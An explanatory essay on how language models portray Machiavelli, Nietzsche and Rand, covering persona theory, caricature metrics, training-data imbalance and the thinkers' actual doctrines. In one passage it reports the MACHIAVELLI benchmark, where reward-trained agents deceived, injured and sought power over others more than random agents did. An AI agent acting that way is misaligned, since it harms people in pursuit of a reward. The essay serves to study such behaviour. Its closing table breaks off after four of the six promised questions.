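# How AI models represent the moral outlooks of historical and literary figures

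## What it means for a model to speak as someone else

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in the voice of a real or invented person. Some of the people they imitate have a reputation for bad morals or none. Examples are Niccolò Machiavelli (1469–1527), the Florentine official who wrote *The Prince*; Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), the German philosopher who attacked Christian morality; and Ayn Rand (1905–1982), the Russian-born American novelist who called selfishness a virtue. A model imitating one of them may give the person's actual views, repeat the reputation, or give something milder than either. Telling these apart requires some understanding of how a model comes to speak as someone else.

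### From text prediction to a persona

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, and predicting that writing well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what Linda knows and what David wants. Similarly, continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some representation of Obama. The paper compares the model to an author and calls the characters the model can write personas.

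At this stage the model has no persona of its own. Developers then post-train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The Assistant becomes the default persona, which users meet when they open a chatbot. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this account explains. Measurements of models' internal activity support the account to some extent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default persona of three open models with 275 other roles and concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default persona.

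A prompt such as "You are Niccolò Machiavelli; answer as he would" is enough to make a model speak as someone else, because it changes the text the model has to continue and therefore which continuations are likely. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe this as role-play. The novels, biographies and interviews in the training text supply a stock of characters, and the conversation narrows down which of them is speaking. They compare this to improvised theatre, since the model has no script and has not settled the part in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A model that has "thought of" an object will name one that fits all its earlier answers, but if the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Regenerating a Nietzsche persona's reply may also produce a different answer,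 so a single striking transcript is weak evidence of how a model portrays Nietzsche.

It is less clear what happens to the Assistant when a model speaks as Machiavelli. *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung's survey of theories of model role-play, found that researchers explain the same experiment in two incompatible ways. Either the model plays the Assistant, who in turn plays another character, or it drops the Assistant and plays the other character directly. The difference matters for historical figures because, if the Assistant is still present, its caution and good manners can be expected to influence whatever the model says as Machiavelli.

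### Style, doctrine, choices and belief

Suppose a student asks a model playing Machiavelli whether a ruler should keep his promises, and gets this (invented) reply: "I have waited in the antechambers of kings, my friend, and never saw a promise outlive its usefulness. The fox signs the treaty and the lion tears it up. Break your word whenever you gain by it, for good and evil are tales for the weak."

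The reply is passable as style, since Machiavelli was a diplomat and the fox and the lion come from *The Prince*, but it fails as doctrine. In the chapter with the two animals, Machiavelli lets a ruler break a promise when keeping it would harm him and the reasons for making it have gone, and advises him to hold to the good where he can. The reply drops those conditions and adds a denial of good and evil that is not in the chapter. From here on, doctrinal fidelity means agreement between what a persona asserts and what the figure's texts support, including the limits the figure placed on a claim. Those limits are the easiest part to lose. A reader who knows Machiavelli only by reputation would probably not notice their absence and might rate the reply highly.

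A model that states the doctrine correctly may still misjudge what the persona would do. It might recite the chapter accurately and then, playing the adviser of a city whose ally is about to betray it, recommend open dialogue, as any chatbot would. According to *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, characters tend to break down over long conversations, when the scene changes and in simulated decisions, and instructions about style alone do not prevent this. Benchmark designers now test these aspects of role-play separately. The overview in *PersonaArena* (2026) lists one benchmark that scores the consistency of 77 literary figures in Chinese dialogue, another that interviews characters to assess their psychology, and a study of how personas affect moral reasoning. The interviews showed that imitating a character's language was not enough to portray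 the character.

A model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun, but it may not treat that denial as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using truth probes, simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. They found that a prompt changes what the model says but has little effect on that representation. Their test statements were mostly outdated factual claims, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, so we can only infer that the finding extends to moral claims like "pity is a weakness". Conversation alone cannot show whether a model believes what it says because, as Berger and Dung point out, a good enough role-player by definition behaves much like someone who holds the beliefs.

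### Caricature, sanitising and flattening

The invented reply is an amoral caricature, a portrayal that keeps a thinker's attack on conventional morality but drops the values and limits the thinker defended. Sanitising is the opposite error. A sanitised Machiavelli would tell the student that a ruler must always keep his word because trust is the foundation of leadership, a milder and more modern view than *The Prince* supports. Flattening removes the differences within a group or a body of thought. A flattened Nietzsche gives the same speech whether the question is about Greek tragedy or the priesthood, and a flattened panel of philosophers agrees far more than real philosophers do. These errors can occur together, since a caricature repeated in answer to every question is also flat.

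Only caricature has a well-developed measure. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) takes its definition from older writing on caricature in general. A caricature must individuate its subject, or distinguish it from others, and exaggerate the features that do so. A complete distortion is not a caricature, because it no longer identifies the subject.

They turned this into a procedure and ran it on GPT-4, now several generations old. For each persona and topic they collected 100 replies. They also collected replies on the topic from an unspecified "person", and replies from the persona with no topic at all. A classifier then tried to tell the persona's replies from the unspecified person's; if it could not, there was no individuation and so no caricature. For exaggeration they found the words typical of the persona and those typical of the topic, drew an axis between the two sets in a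 numerical space that represents meaning, and computed how far the replies leaned towards the persona's end. Writing s for that average lean, the score is

exaggeration = [s(persona on topic) − s(person on topic)] / [s(persona, no topic) − s(person on topic)]

A score of 0 means that the persona answers the question much as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that it talks as it does when nobody has asked it anything in particular.

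Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on personas from social groups defined by race, gender, age or politics, and it made nearly all of them recognisable. In simulated online forum posts, broad topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and "Philosophy and Religion" was among the five topics with the most exaggeration. The researchers did not test named thinkers, but if the pattern holds for them, a question such as "What is morality?" would probably produce more caricature than a question about a specific treaty.

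Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, applied the method to history. They had GPT-4o describe each of 197 events from 2000 to early 2025 twice, once as someone directly affected and once as someone at a distance. For the 2022 ruling that ended federal protection of abortion in the United States, the personas were a woman seeking an abortion and a pro-life advocate. Exaggeration averaged 0.458 for the directly affected personas and 0.384 for the others, a moderate difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern. These personas are roles in recent events, not historical individuals. Lamia and colleagues also warn that the score may reflect expressive style rather than exaggeration. That would be a serious problem with Nietzsche, whose own style is unrestrained.

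The measure has a larger gap when it comes to doctrinal fidelity, because it compares a model's output only with other output from the same model, not with anything the thinker wrote. A Machiavelli persona that kept returning to princes and fortune could score as exaggerated even if it got every doctrine right. If the model sanitised the thinker's views, this would show up, if at all, as weak individuation, with the persona's answers becoming more like those of the unspecified person.

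### More text about the thinker than by the thinker

Models that learn from text can be expected to caricature a thinker like Machiavelli, because other people have written far more about his books than he wrote himself. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1997), in *The Originality of Machiavelli*, counted more than twenty major interpretations of *The Prince* and the *Discourses*, along with many lesser ones. There are also study guides, management advice, quotation pages and the everyday use of "Machiavellian" as an insult. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) notes that a model's weights encode primary and secondary philosophical texts together with "popular articles and informal commentary". Training rewards a model for predicting all of this text, and the objective gives the thinker's own sentences no priority over a stranger's summary of them.

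Few developers of leading models publish what they train on, but *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the mix for an open model. Web pages supply 76.1 percent of the main training text and academic PDFs 13.6 percent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04 percent, and there is no separate source of books. Two of the cleaning steps probably tilt the balance further toward writing about these thinkers and away from their own works. The developers kept only English documents, so Machiavelli and Nietzsche appear in translation rather than in Italian and German. They also removed duplicates, which cut the number of web documents by three quarters. If a hundred websites carried the same old translation of *The Prince*, only one or a few copies would remain, while a hundred differently worded essays about it would survive. The developers later repeated pages that a classifier rated as high in quality, which may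 restore some of the loss. Nobody has published a count for these three thinkers, so the size of the imbalance is a guess, but its direction is fairly clear.

A model can hold a detailed account of a well-known work. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 classics, once from memory and once with the full text. Summaries of most books were more complete when the models had the full text, but for a few very famous ones, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory scored higher in several set-ups. The test covered plots, and its instructions excluded philosophical discussion. It therefore didn't measure how well models keep track of an author's ideas, such as what Rand meant by selfishness, which is harder than remembering what happens in *Atlas Shrugged*.

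### Value pluralism, relativism and amorality

Much of the popular commentary on Machiavelli confuses three positions that philosophers distinguish. Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. A pluralist may hold that mercy and the safety of a city are both good, that a ruler sometimes has to give up one for the other, and that either choice involves a real loss. Relativism is the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a culture or a person, so cruelty might be wrong by Florentine standards and permissible by another city's, with no further fact about who is right. Amorality is indifference to morality, so an amoralist does not count the wrongness of an act as a reason against it.

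The distinction matters here because of Berlin's influential reading of Machiavelli, which holds that his challenge to simple views of morality unintentionally helped lead to value pluralism and toleration. On that reading, the line "good and evil are tales for the weak" replaces a conflict between real values with amorality. But Berlin's reading is one of the twenty or more that he counted. Anyone who grades a Machiavelli persona on doctrine has to decide which readings the texts allow, and should state that decision. Pluralism also doesn't fit all three thinkers. Rand defended a single standard, rational self-interest, so a model that presented her as a pluralist would be sanitising her.

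### What each kind of evidence can show

No large controlled study appears to have scored personas of Machiavelli, Nietzsche and Rand against their own writings. Most of the evidence about these personas is indirect, and it comes in several kinds that test different parts of a portrayal.

Expert judgement comes closest to testing doctrine, because a scholar who knows the texts can notice a missing condition. However, experts disagree, and an expert asked whether a passage sounds authentic may be judging its style. Surveys that compare simulated philosophers with real ones are better at detecting flattening, because they cover many people and produce numbers. But they record positions without the reasons or limits attached to them, and their results may not hold for other models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) acknowledges that models' answers have matched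 human answers in a variety of experiments, but shows that models can differ substantially from one another.

Tests of moral reasoning give a model a named theory and a case, and check whether its verdict follows from the theory. They show how well the model applies a doctrine to a choice, but are less informative for writers like Nietzsche, who left no procedure to apply. Benchmarks built on fictional characters also test choices, and they include egoists and villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that the quality of role-play fell as the characters became less moral, which is consistent with models sanitising them.

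In such benchmarks, other models often score the replies, and their ratings of role-play can differ from people's. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case in which a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, the Jedi master from *Star Wars*. One reply stays in character and the other explains that it comes from an AI. Six of seven human judges preferred the reply that stayed in character and the seventh had no preference, but 12 of 21 model judges chose the reply that broke character. This is a single, contested example, but a judge with that preference would give lower scores to portrayals that stay in character.

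Only measurements of a model's internal activity bear directly on what it believes. Outside researchers mostly run them on open models, where they have the necessary access, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may be measuring how likely a statement is to appear in text. Records of chatbots in classrooms and apps preserve what a persona told an actual student, but often omit the prompt or the model's version. They also rarely include the ordinary conversations needed to estimate how common bad answers were.

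## What Machiavelli, Nietzsche and Rand argued, and how they came to stand for amorality

Judging whether a model has misrepresented a thinker requires knowing what the thinker argued, which is easier to establish for some than for others. Rand set out her ethics in a single lecture, with definitions. Nietzsche wrote aphorisms and polemics over sixteen years and changed his mind during that time. Machiavelli left two political books that seem to favour different governments, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli (1469—1527)*, scholars still disagree about his sincerity, the unity of his works and the content of his teaching. Each of the three attacked a morality that most of their readers held, and did so by a standard he or she thought better, which the caricature of them as amoral leaves out.

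### Machiavelli's advice to rulers

Machiavelli worked for the Florentine republic as a secretary and diplomat from 1498 until 1512, when Spanish and papal troops helped the Medici family return to power. The Medici dismissed him, wrongly suspected him of conspiracy, and imprisoned and tortured him. He wrote *The Prince* on his farm late in 1513. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli*, one of his aims was to regain his position in Florentine politics.

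In chapter 15 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli rejects the teaching of earlier advice books for rulers that a good man would make a successful king. He grants that mercy, generosity, honesty and piety are virtues, and that a prince who had all of them would deserve praise. But he argues that someone who always insists on acting well will be ruined among so many people who do not, so a prince must learn how to act badly and let necessity decide when he does. This advice depends on how other people behave, and in chapter 18 Machiavelli says that his rule about breaking promises would be a bad one if all men were good.

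In chapter 17 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli considers whether it is better for a prince to be loved or feared. Ideally a prince would be both, but Machiavelli thinks the two are hard to combine and fear is safer, because people break bonds of affection when it suits them, while dread of punishment restrains them. Popular quotations usually stop there. Machiavelli then warns the prince not to make himself hated, which he can avoid by leaving his subjects' property and women alone. He adds that the prince should put someone to death only with a proper justification and an evident cause.

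Chapter 8 of *The Prince*, on men who rise by crime, is the hardest test of what Machiavelli valued. Agathocles, a potter's son, made himself tyrant of Syracuse by calling the senate and the richest citizens to a meeting, where his soldiers killed them. Machiavelli writes that a man who kills his fellow citizens and betrays his friends can win power that way but not glory. He refuses Agathocles a place among the most excellent men, which he would have no reason to do if he judged men only by their success. Yet a few paragraphs later he counts Agathocles among the rulers who used cruelty well, committing it all at once for their own safety and then stopping, rather than letting it grow with time. According to Berlin, Machiavelli denies Agathocles glory because Agathocles was more vicious than his success required. Some other scholars suspect that the condemnation is ironic.

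Machiavelli shows his preference for republics in the *Discourses*, his commentary on the Roman historian Livy. He distinguishes a people that lives securely from one that lives freely. The French king's subjects live securely because laws and a strong court restrain both king and nobles, but they have no weapons and no share in government. Freedom requires armed citizens who take part in politics and quarrel over it. Machiavelli credits the conflicts between nobles and common people with giving the Roman Republic its liberty and good laws, though other writers blamed them for its fall. He calls the people more prudent and more stable than a prince, and adds that a good man can persuade an unruly crowd to change course, while a wicked prince can be stopped only by force.

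Machiavelli's *Discourses* contains ruthless advice, as *The Prince* does. He says that when the safety of one's country is at stake, nobody should stop to consider what is just or merciful. He blames Giovanpaolo Baglioni, the lord of Perugia, for failing to murder Pope Julius II when he had the chance. He also advises a new ruler who has seized a province to remake everything in it, down to moving the inhabitants from place to place. Then he calls these methods enemies to all government, "not merely Christian but human", and says that anyone ought to live as a private citizen rather than be a king by such means. But he adds that a ruler who will not take that better path has to take the evil one, and that most men ruin themselves by trying something in between. An AI model playing Machiavelli would misrepresent this passage if it quoted only the advice or only the revulsion.

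### Berlin's two moralities

Berlin thought that this passage expressed Machiavelli's position most clearly. He had read a first draft of his essay to political scientists in 1953, and a long extract appeared as *The Question of Machiavelli* (1971). In the essay he argued mainly against the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce, whose interpretation had dominated the subject. Croce held that Machiavelli accepted ordinary morality, found that it did not work in politics, and described with anguish the crimes that politics required. On that view, morality is separate from the technique of getting and keeping power.

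Berlin agreed that Machiavelli accepted the ordinary meanings of moral words. Machiavelli never claims that cruelty is really kindness or that humility is a vice, as a more systematic philosopher might have done. He claims that people who live by meekness, forgiveness and the hope of heaven will not defend a city against bullies. He wants a city like republican Rome, with its courage, public spirit, discipline and glory. Unlike Croce, Berlin thought these qualities had moral worth and were not just tools for holding power. Machiavelli took for granted the view of Aristotle and the Romans that human beings are made for life in a community, so the community's flourishing is a moral end in itself. The conflict in his books is therefore between a civic, pagan morality and a Christian one, and he tells his readers to choose between them.

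Berlin then draws a conclusion that Machiavelli never drew. If both ways of life are ultimate ends, and no common measure ranks one above the other, there is more than one right answer to how people should live. That contradicts an assumption Berlin finds in Western thought from Plato onwards, that all genuine values must fit together in some perfect society. Giving up this assumption removes one of the great justifications for forcing a single ideal on everybody, which makes toleration easier to defend. Berlin therefore sees Machiavelli as a founder of value pluralism, though an unintending one. Machiavelli himself "remained a monist, albeit a pagan one", and Berlin finds no trace in him of the agony felt by readers who want to keep both moralities.

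Berlin discusses some of the evidence against this reading. Machiavelli twice says that Christianity did its damage because people misinterpreted it or the Church corrupted it, and that Christian states would be happier if their rulers had kept to the religion as its founder gave it. If he meant this, the two moralities could in principle coexist. Berlin suspects he was paying lip service, and argues that a Christianity martial enough to satisfy Machiavelli would hardly be Christianity. But Berlin also concedes that real societies mix the two ways of life all the time, and that Machiavelli confused two claims: that ultimate ideals can conflict, and that conventional ideals are impossible to achieve. The first is a serious philosophical thesis, but Machiavelli's examples mostly support the second.

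On Berlin's reading, a faithful Machiavelli persona would say that a man may save his soul or serve a great city, that he often cannot do both, and that it prefers the city. A persona that announced a belief in plural values would be expressing Berlin's own view, and one that agonised over the choice would sound more like Croce.

Scholars disagree about how to read Machiavelli. In 1958 the political philosopher Leo Strauss called him a "teacher of evil" because he advises rulers to put cruelty, fear and deception before justice and mercy, though Strauss thought this description incomplete. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, gives a milder reading, in which a prince does good if he can and evil only if he must, and liberty is the central value of Machiavelli's politics. In the eighteenth century Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought *The Prince* was written to expose princes for the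 benefit of the people. Garrett Mattingly later called it satire, but Isaiah Berlin replied that no work seemed to him to read less like one. The political theorist Mary Dietz has proposed that the book was a trap, because its advice to arm the people would have brought down any Medici who followed it.

The reference works a grader might consult also contain contested interpretations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Machiavelli recognises no moral basis for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate uses of power, a much harsher reading than Berlin's. But these scholars agree that Machiavelli wrote his conditions and disagree only about what he meant by them, so a grader can mark a persona down for leaving them out without settling the dispute.

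### How Machiavelli became the Machiavel

Within a few decades of Machiavelli's death, his critics began dropping the conditions he had placed on his advice. Reginald Pole, an English cardinal, wrote around 1539 that *The Prince* had been written by Satan's finger, and in the 1550s the Church put Machiavelli on its Index of forbidden books. The most influential attack came in 1576 from Innocent Gentillet, a French Protestant lawyer. Four years earlier, Catholics had killed thousands of Protestants in the massacre that began on St Bartholomew's Day. Gentillet blamed the Italian courtiers around the queen mother, Catherine de' Medici, to whose father Machiavelli had dedicated *The Prince*. He took fifty maxims from Machiavelli's books and refuted them one by one. Whether or not Gentillet intended it, presenting the advice as a list of maxims made it easy to overlook the circumstances in which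 it was supposed to apply.

Elizabethan playwrights turned the maxims into a character. Christopher Marlowe opened *The Jew of Malta*, around 1590, with a speaker named Machevill who calls religion a childish toy and says there is no sin but ignorance. Shakespeare's future Richard III boasts that he could send "the murderous Machiavel" to school. Literary historians used to think that English playwrights knew Machiavelli only through Gentillet, but Italian editions printed in London and manuscript translations were already circulating, so some playwrights could have read him. The stage Machiavel plots and poisons for his own advancement and has no interest in the liberty of cities. The invented reply in which good and evil are "tales for the weak" is much closer to Marlowe than to anything in *The Prince*.

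In the 1950s the psychologist Richard Christie turned the stage type into a personality measure. He took statements from *The Prince* and the *Discourses*, added some of his own, and asked people how far they agreed. He and Florence Geis published the results in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970). The best-known version of their questionnaire, the Mach IV, has twenty statements. Half express a manipulative or cynical outlook, such as that the best way to handle people is to tell them what they want to hear. The rest express the reverse, such as that most people are basically good and kind. Later psychologists grouped Machiavellianism with narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad".

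Some of the scale's items match the texts. Machiavelli's opinion of human nature in chapter 17 of *The Prince* is as low as any high scorer's. But the scale doesn't measure whether someone acts for the good of their city, so a person who deceives a colleague to win a promotion and a person who deceives an invader to save a republic could get the same score. In Berlin's reading, Machiavelli has little interest in the careers of ambitious individuals. Language models simulate people's answers to the scale poorly, but even a perfect simulation would be evidence about a personality trait rather than about Machiavelli.

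AI researchers have used the name in much the same way. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan, Zou et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark with the acronym MACHIAVELLI, made up of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. An agent reads each scene, picks one of the listed actions and earns points for reaching goals, while labels written by GPT-4 record how often its choices deceive, injure or gain power over others. Agents trained only to collect points tended to behave worse than agents choosing at random. Prompting a model to act morally reduced the harm but usually also lowered its score. The games test whether an agent will harm people in pursuit of a reward. The scoring does not involve Machiavelli's views, so the results cannot show how well a model would play him.

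### What Nietzsche attacked and what he kept

Nietzsche called himself an immoralist, which makes the caricature of him as amoral easy to believe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, Brian Leiter points out that Nietzsche used the same German words for the morality he attacked and for a "higher morality" he approved of. Interpreters therefore have to explain what distinguishes the moralities he attacked from those he didn't.

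Leiter's answer has two parts. The moralities that Nietzsche attacks usually assume that people have free will, that we can know their motives well enough to judge them, and that people are similar enough for one code to suit everyone. Nietzsche denies all three. He argues that nobody creates himself, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what he does, and that most of what moves us is unconscious. To show that people differ, he tells the story of Cornaro, an Italian who lived to a great age on very little food and recommended his diet to the world. According to Nietzsche, the diet suited Cornaro only because he had an extraordinarily slow metabolism, and he fell ill when he ate more. Nietzsche thinks that people need different moral codes just as they need different diets.

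According to Leiter, Nietzsche objects less to the false assumptions behind the prevailing norms than to their effect. In Nietzsche's view, these norms benefit ordinary people and hold back the rare individuals capable of great things. A gifted person who learns to think of ambition as sinful and of suffering as something to abolish may never do the work he could have done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Ethics* likewise describes an ideal of health and vitality for "higher types" and Nietzsche's denial that suffering is bad in itself. The people Nietzsche admired include Goethe, who was not a brutal man.

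Nietzsche still considered some conduct better than other conduct. In section 103 of *Daybreak* (1881), he says that he denies morality as he denies alchemy. He accepts that there were alchemists who believed in their premises and acted on them, but he rejects the premises. He adds that only a fool would deny that people should avoid many actions called immoral and perform many called moral, but he thinks they should do so "for other reasons than hitherto". A Nietzsche persona that recommended murder because morality is an illusion would contradict this passage.

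The other passage is in the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), where Nietzsche tells a story about how "good" came to have two opposites, "bad" and "evil". Ancient nobles called themselves "good", meaning strong, truthful and high-born, and called common people "bad", with more contempt than hatred. The people they ruled resented them, named them "evil", and then called themselves good for being humble and harmless. In section 17, at the end of the essay, Nietzsche says that his slogan "beyond good and evil", which he had used as a book title, at least does not mean beyond good and bad. He wants to get rid of the moral vocabulary of resentment, but he still ranks some people and ways of life far above others.

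The texts support a harsh reading of that ranking. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche writes that every advance of humanity has been the work of an aristocratic society, which needs slavery in some sense. He adds that a healthy aristocracy accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people for its sake. He describes life itself as essentially injury and the overpowering of the weaker. He limits this claim just beforehand by allowing that refraining from injury can be good manners among people of similar strength, but it remains harsh. In section 2 of *The Antichrist*, finished in 1888, he says that the weak and the failures should perish and that others should help them do so.

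Interpreters read these passages differently. Walter Kaufmann, whose 1950 book and later translations made Nietzsche respectable in English, emphasised self-mastery and took much of the violent language to be about the inner life. His critics think he made Nietzsche too mild. If they are right, people were sanitising Nietzsche long before chatbots existed. Leiter finds illiberal attitudes in Nietzsche, including a plain rejection of human moral equality, but no theory of the state or programme for remaking society. He thinks Nietzsche wrote for a few higher individuals who wrongly believe that common morality is good for them.

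Scholars also disagree about the standard behind the ranking. Richard Schacht takes it to be the preservation and enhancement of life. Leiter takes it to be human excellence, and because he reads Nietzsche as denying that there are objective facts about value, he concludes that Nietzsche cannot claim his preference is truer than anyone else's. Raymond Geuss and Alexander Nehamas instead emphasise Nietzsche's objection to the demand that morality apply to everyone, whatever its effects. A persona that declares life the measure of all values adopts one respectable position in this debate, but almost no interpreter would recognise a Nietzsche who believes in equal human worth.

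### The editing of *The Will to Power*

Nietzsche collapsed in January 1889 and never recovered his sanity. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, the widow of an antisemitic agitator, took control of his papers. He had planned a large book called *The Will to Power* but had given up the plan in 1888. She and a small group of editors, among them Nietzsche's friend Heinrich Köselitz, published a book under that title. They took notes from different years, including some Nietzsche had discarded, and arranged them under headings from one of his abandoned outlines. Their first version, in 1901, had 483 sections, and by 1906 there were 1,067.

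Many readers took The Will to Power, a book compiled from Nietzsche's notebooks after his death, for his main work. Alfred Baeumler, a philosopher who joined the Nazi party, used it to present Nietzsche as a theorist of struggle between peoples. He had to explain away the books Nietzsche published himself, which mock German nationalism and express contempt for antisemites. From the 1960s, two Italian scholars, Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari, published the notebooks in the order Nietzsche wrote them. Their edition showed that he had never finished such a book.

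The harshest sentences quoted above come from books that Nietzsche wrote for publication, so his sister's editing doesn't account for them. Her editing mostly explains why people came to think he had a system centred on power. The unpublished notes still have some value, and Leiter cites several of them alongside the published works. A persona that quotes *The Will to Power* has not necessarily misrepresented Nietzsche, but a grader should give the notes less weight than the books he published.

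### Rand's rational egoism

Rand left less room for interpretation. She named her philosophy Objectivism and set out its moral theory in a 1961 lecture, "The Objectivist Ethics", later published in *The Virtue of Selfishness* (Rand, 1964). She defines a value as something one acts to gain or keep. She argues that only a being that faces alternatives can have values, and that the basic alternative is life or death. She imagines an indestructible robot that nothing can harm or help, and concludes that it could have no interests or goals. On her account, an organism's own life is therefore its ultimate value and the standard for all its other values.

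Plants and animals pursue that standard automatically, but human beings survive by reason, and they have to choose to think. So the good is whatever suits the life of a rational being over a whole lifetime, and each person's proper purpose is his or her own life. Although Rand has a reputation for permitting anything, she derives a long and demanding list of virtues from this. The main three are rationality, productiveness and pride. By pride she means the ambition to make oneself morally perfect. Independence, integrity, honesty and justice are aspects of rationality.

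Rand argues that people should deal with one another as traders, who earn what they get, give value for value, and treat others as independent equals. Each person should live for his own sake, "neither sacrificing himself to others nor sacrificing others to ...". In politics, she holds that private persons and governments may use physical force only against those who start its use. She calls robbers and swindlers parasites because they can survive only while someone else thinks and produces. She also maintains that the interests of rational people do not conflict, as long as nobody wants what he has not earned.

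Rand anticipated the caricature and partly blamed Nietzsche for it. In her *Introduction to The Virtue of Selfishness* (1964), she warns against "Nietzschean egoists", who think any action is good if they intend it for their own benefit. She considers this view the other side of altruism, since both judge actions only by who benefits and not by what is worth having. In the lecture, she describes Nietzsche's ethics as the selfish pursuit of one's own whims. Leiter's account gives little support to that description, but a faithful Rand persona should repeat it, because portraying her accurately includes reproducing her mistakes about other people. Giving Rand and Nietzsche the same "amoral egoist" voice would misrepresent both.

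Readers most often misjudge Rand's views on helping others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), she denied that charity is a duty or a major virtue, and thought it wrong to give up something one values for something one values less. But she approved of helping strangers in an emergency when the risk is small, and called people psychopaths if they would do nothing for a man or a dog hit by a car. Her fictional heroes are often generous, and she sometimes was too.

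### Objections to Rand's argument

Few academic philosophers have taken Rand seriously, partly because of her contemptuous tone and her failure to consider objections, according to the same encyclopedia entry. The entry also includes the objection that her imaginary robot shows at most that a thing nobody could damage would have no values. Real robots break, and one could say that they have needs of a sort, so the example does not prove that values require life.

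A more serious difficulty is that the "ought" Rand thought she had derived from the facts of life applies only to someone who has chosen to live. If we ought to make that choice, her derivation began with an "ought". If the choice is morally optional, a suicide bomber who has chosen death seems to do no wrong in killing bystanders, a conclusion Rand would have hated.

Successful predators such as Stalin and Mao, who lived long lives by terror, are another problem for Rand's argument. She answers that dictators and criminals succeed only for "the range of a moment". She is right that a society made up entirely of looters would starve, but that doesn't mean a few looters among many producers will fail. Some of her defenders reply that the goal is a life proper to a rational being, or happiness in Aristotle's sense of flourishing, rather than bare survival. On either reading, a tyrant has already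 missed it. This reply fits her novels, whose heroes risk their lives for what they love. But it makes virtue part of the definition of a good life, and critics find that conception of happiness unconvincing.

The last objection is about why we should treat other people well. Suppose someone spitefully steps on another person's gouty toe. An egoist has to say that this is wrong because spite and injustice harm the person who commits them. But the act is unjust only because of what it does to the victim. If stepping on the toe cured the gout, and someone did it for that reason, there would be no injustice. The explanation therefore has to start with the harm to the victim, rather than with the harm to the wrongdoer, as it does in Rand's theory.

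I find it useful to separate two questions here that chatbots and their critics easily run together.

Rand undoubtedly condemned predation, though her critics have a strong case that her premises don't rule it out. A Rand persona that recommends fraud whenever it is advantageous is therefore expressing a conclusion critics draw from her premises rather than her own view.

### How Rand's egoism came to mean predation

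Much of the confusion about Rand comes from the word "selfishness", which had a bad reputation before she used it. Hicks (2022), in *The Virtue of Selfishness by Ayn Rand*, describes a traditional view in which a self-interested person ignores the interests of others and so harms them. Rand herself wrote that in popular usage the word calls up a murderous brute who tramples over corpses to get what he wants. She kept it anyway, and when people asked why she used a term that frightened them, she answered: "For the reason that makes you afraid of it." A reader who saw only the cover of Rand's book would reasonably expect it to defend that kind of person.

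Hostile reviewers helped make Rand a symbol of amorality. Whittaker Chambers, reviewing *Atlas Shrugged* for the conservative magazine *National Review* in 1957, claimed that he could hear a voice on almost every page ordering people to the gas chamber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some professional philosophers have dismissed Rand on hearsay.

The caricature also has some basis in her early work. Rand read a great deal of Nietzsche in her youth, and in the first edition of *We the Living* (1936) her heroine speaks of the masses as mud to trample and fuel to burn. Rand cut those lines from the 1959 edition. Someone who sets up a Rand persona should therefore specify whether it represents her early or later views, since a line that grossly misrepresents the position in "The Objectivist Ethics" may have a source in the 1936 novel.

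### Six test questions

The table gives two questions for each thinker, each with the answer the texts support and the two ways of getting it wrong. The questions are illustrative and haven't been validated as a test, and the table doesn't show how models answer them.

| Question | Answer the texts support | Caricatured answer | Sanitised answer | Do scholars disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavelli: Does Agathocles deserve admiration? | He won power but not glory. His cruelty was excessive, though he had the sense to commit it all at once. | Yes. He won, and nothing else counts. | No. Violence never secures power. | Yes, on whether Machiavelli's condemnation is sincere |
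| Machiavelli: Is a prince better than a republic? | A republic is better where the citizens are fit for it. Founding or rescuing a corrupt state may take one man. | Yes. The people need a master. | No. Every person has an equal right to vote. | Yes, on how *The Prince* fits with the *Discourses* |
| Nietzsche: Does "beyond good and evil" mean that anything goes? | No. It rejects a morality born of resentment and keeps a ranking of good and bad. | Yes. The strong make their own rules. | No. It means respecting other people's values. | Not on this point, but on what the ranking rests on |
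| Nietzsche: Are all people of equal worth? | No. Higher types matter more, and a morality made for everyone holds them back. | No, so do whatever you like to the weak. | Yes. Anyone can become great through self-belief. | Yes, on whether a political programme follows |
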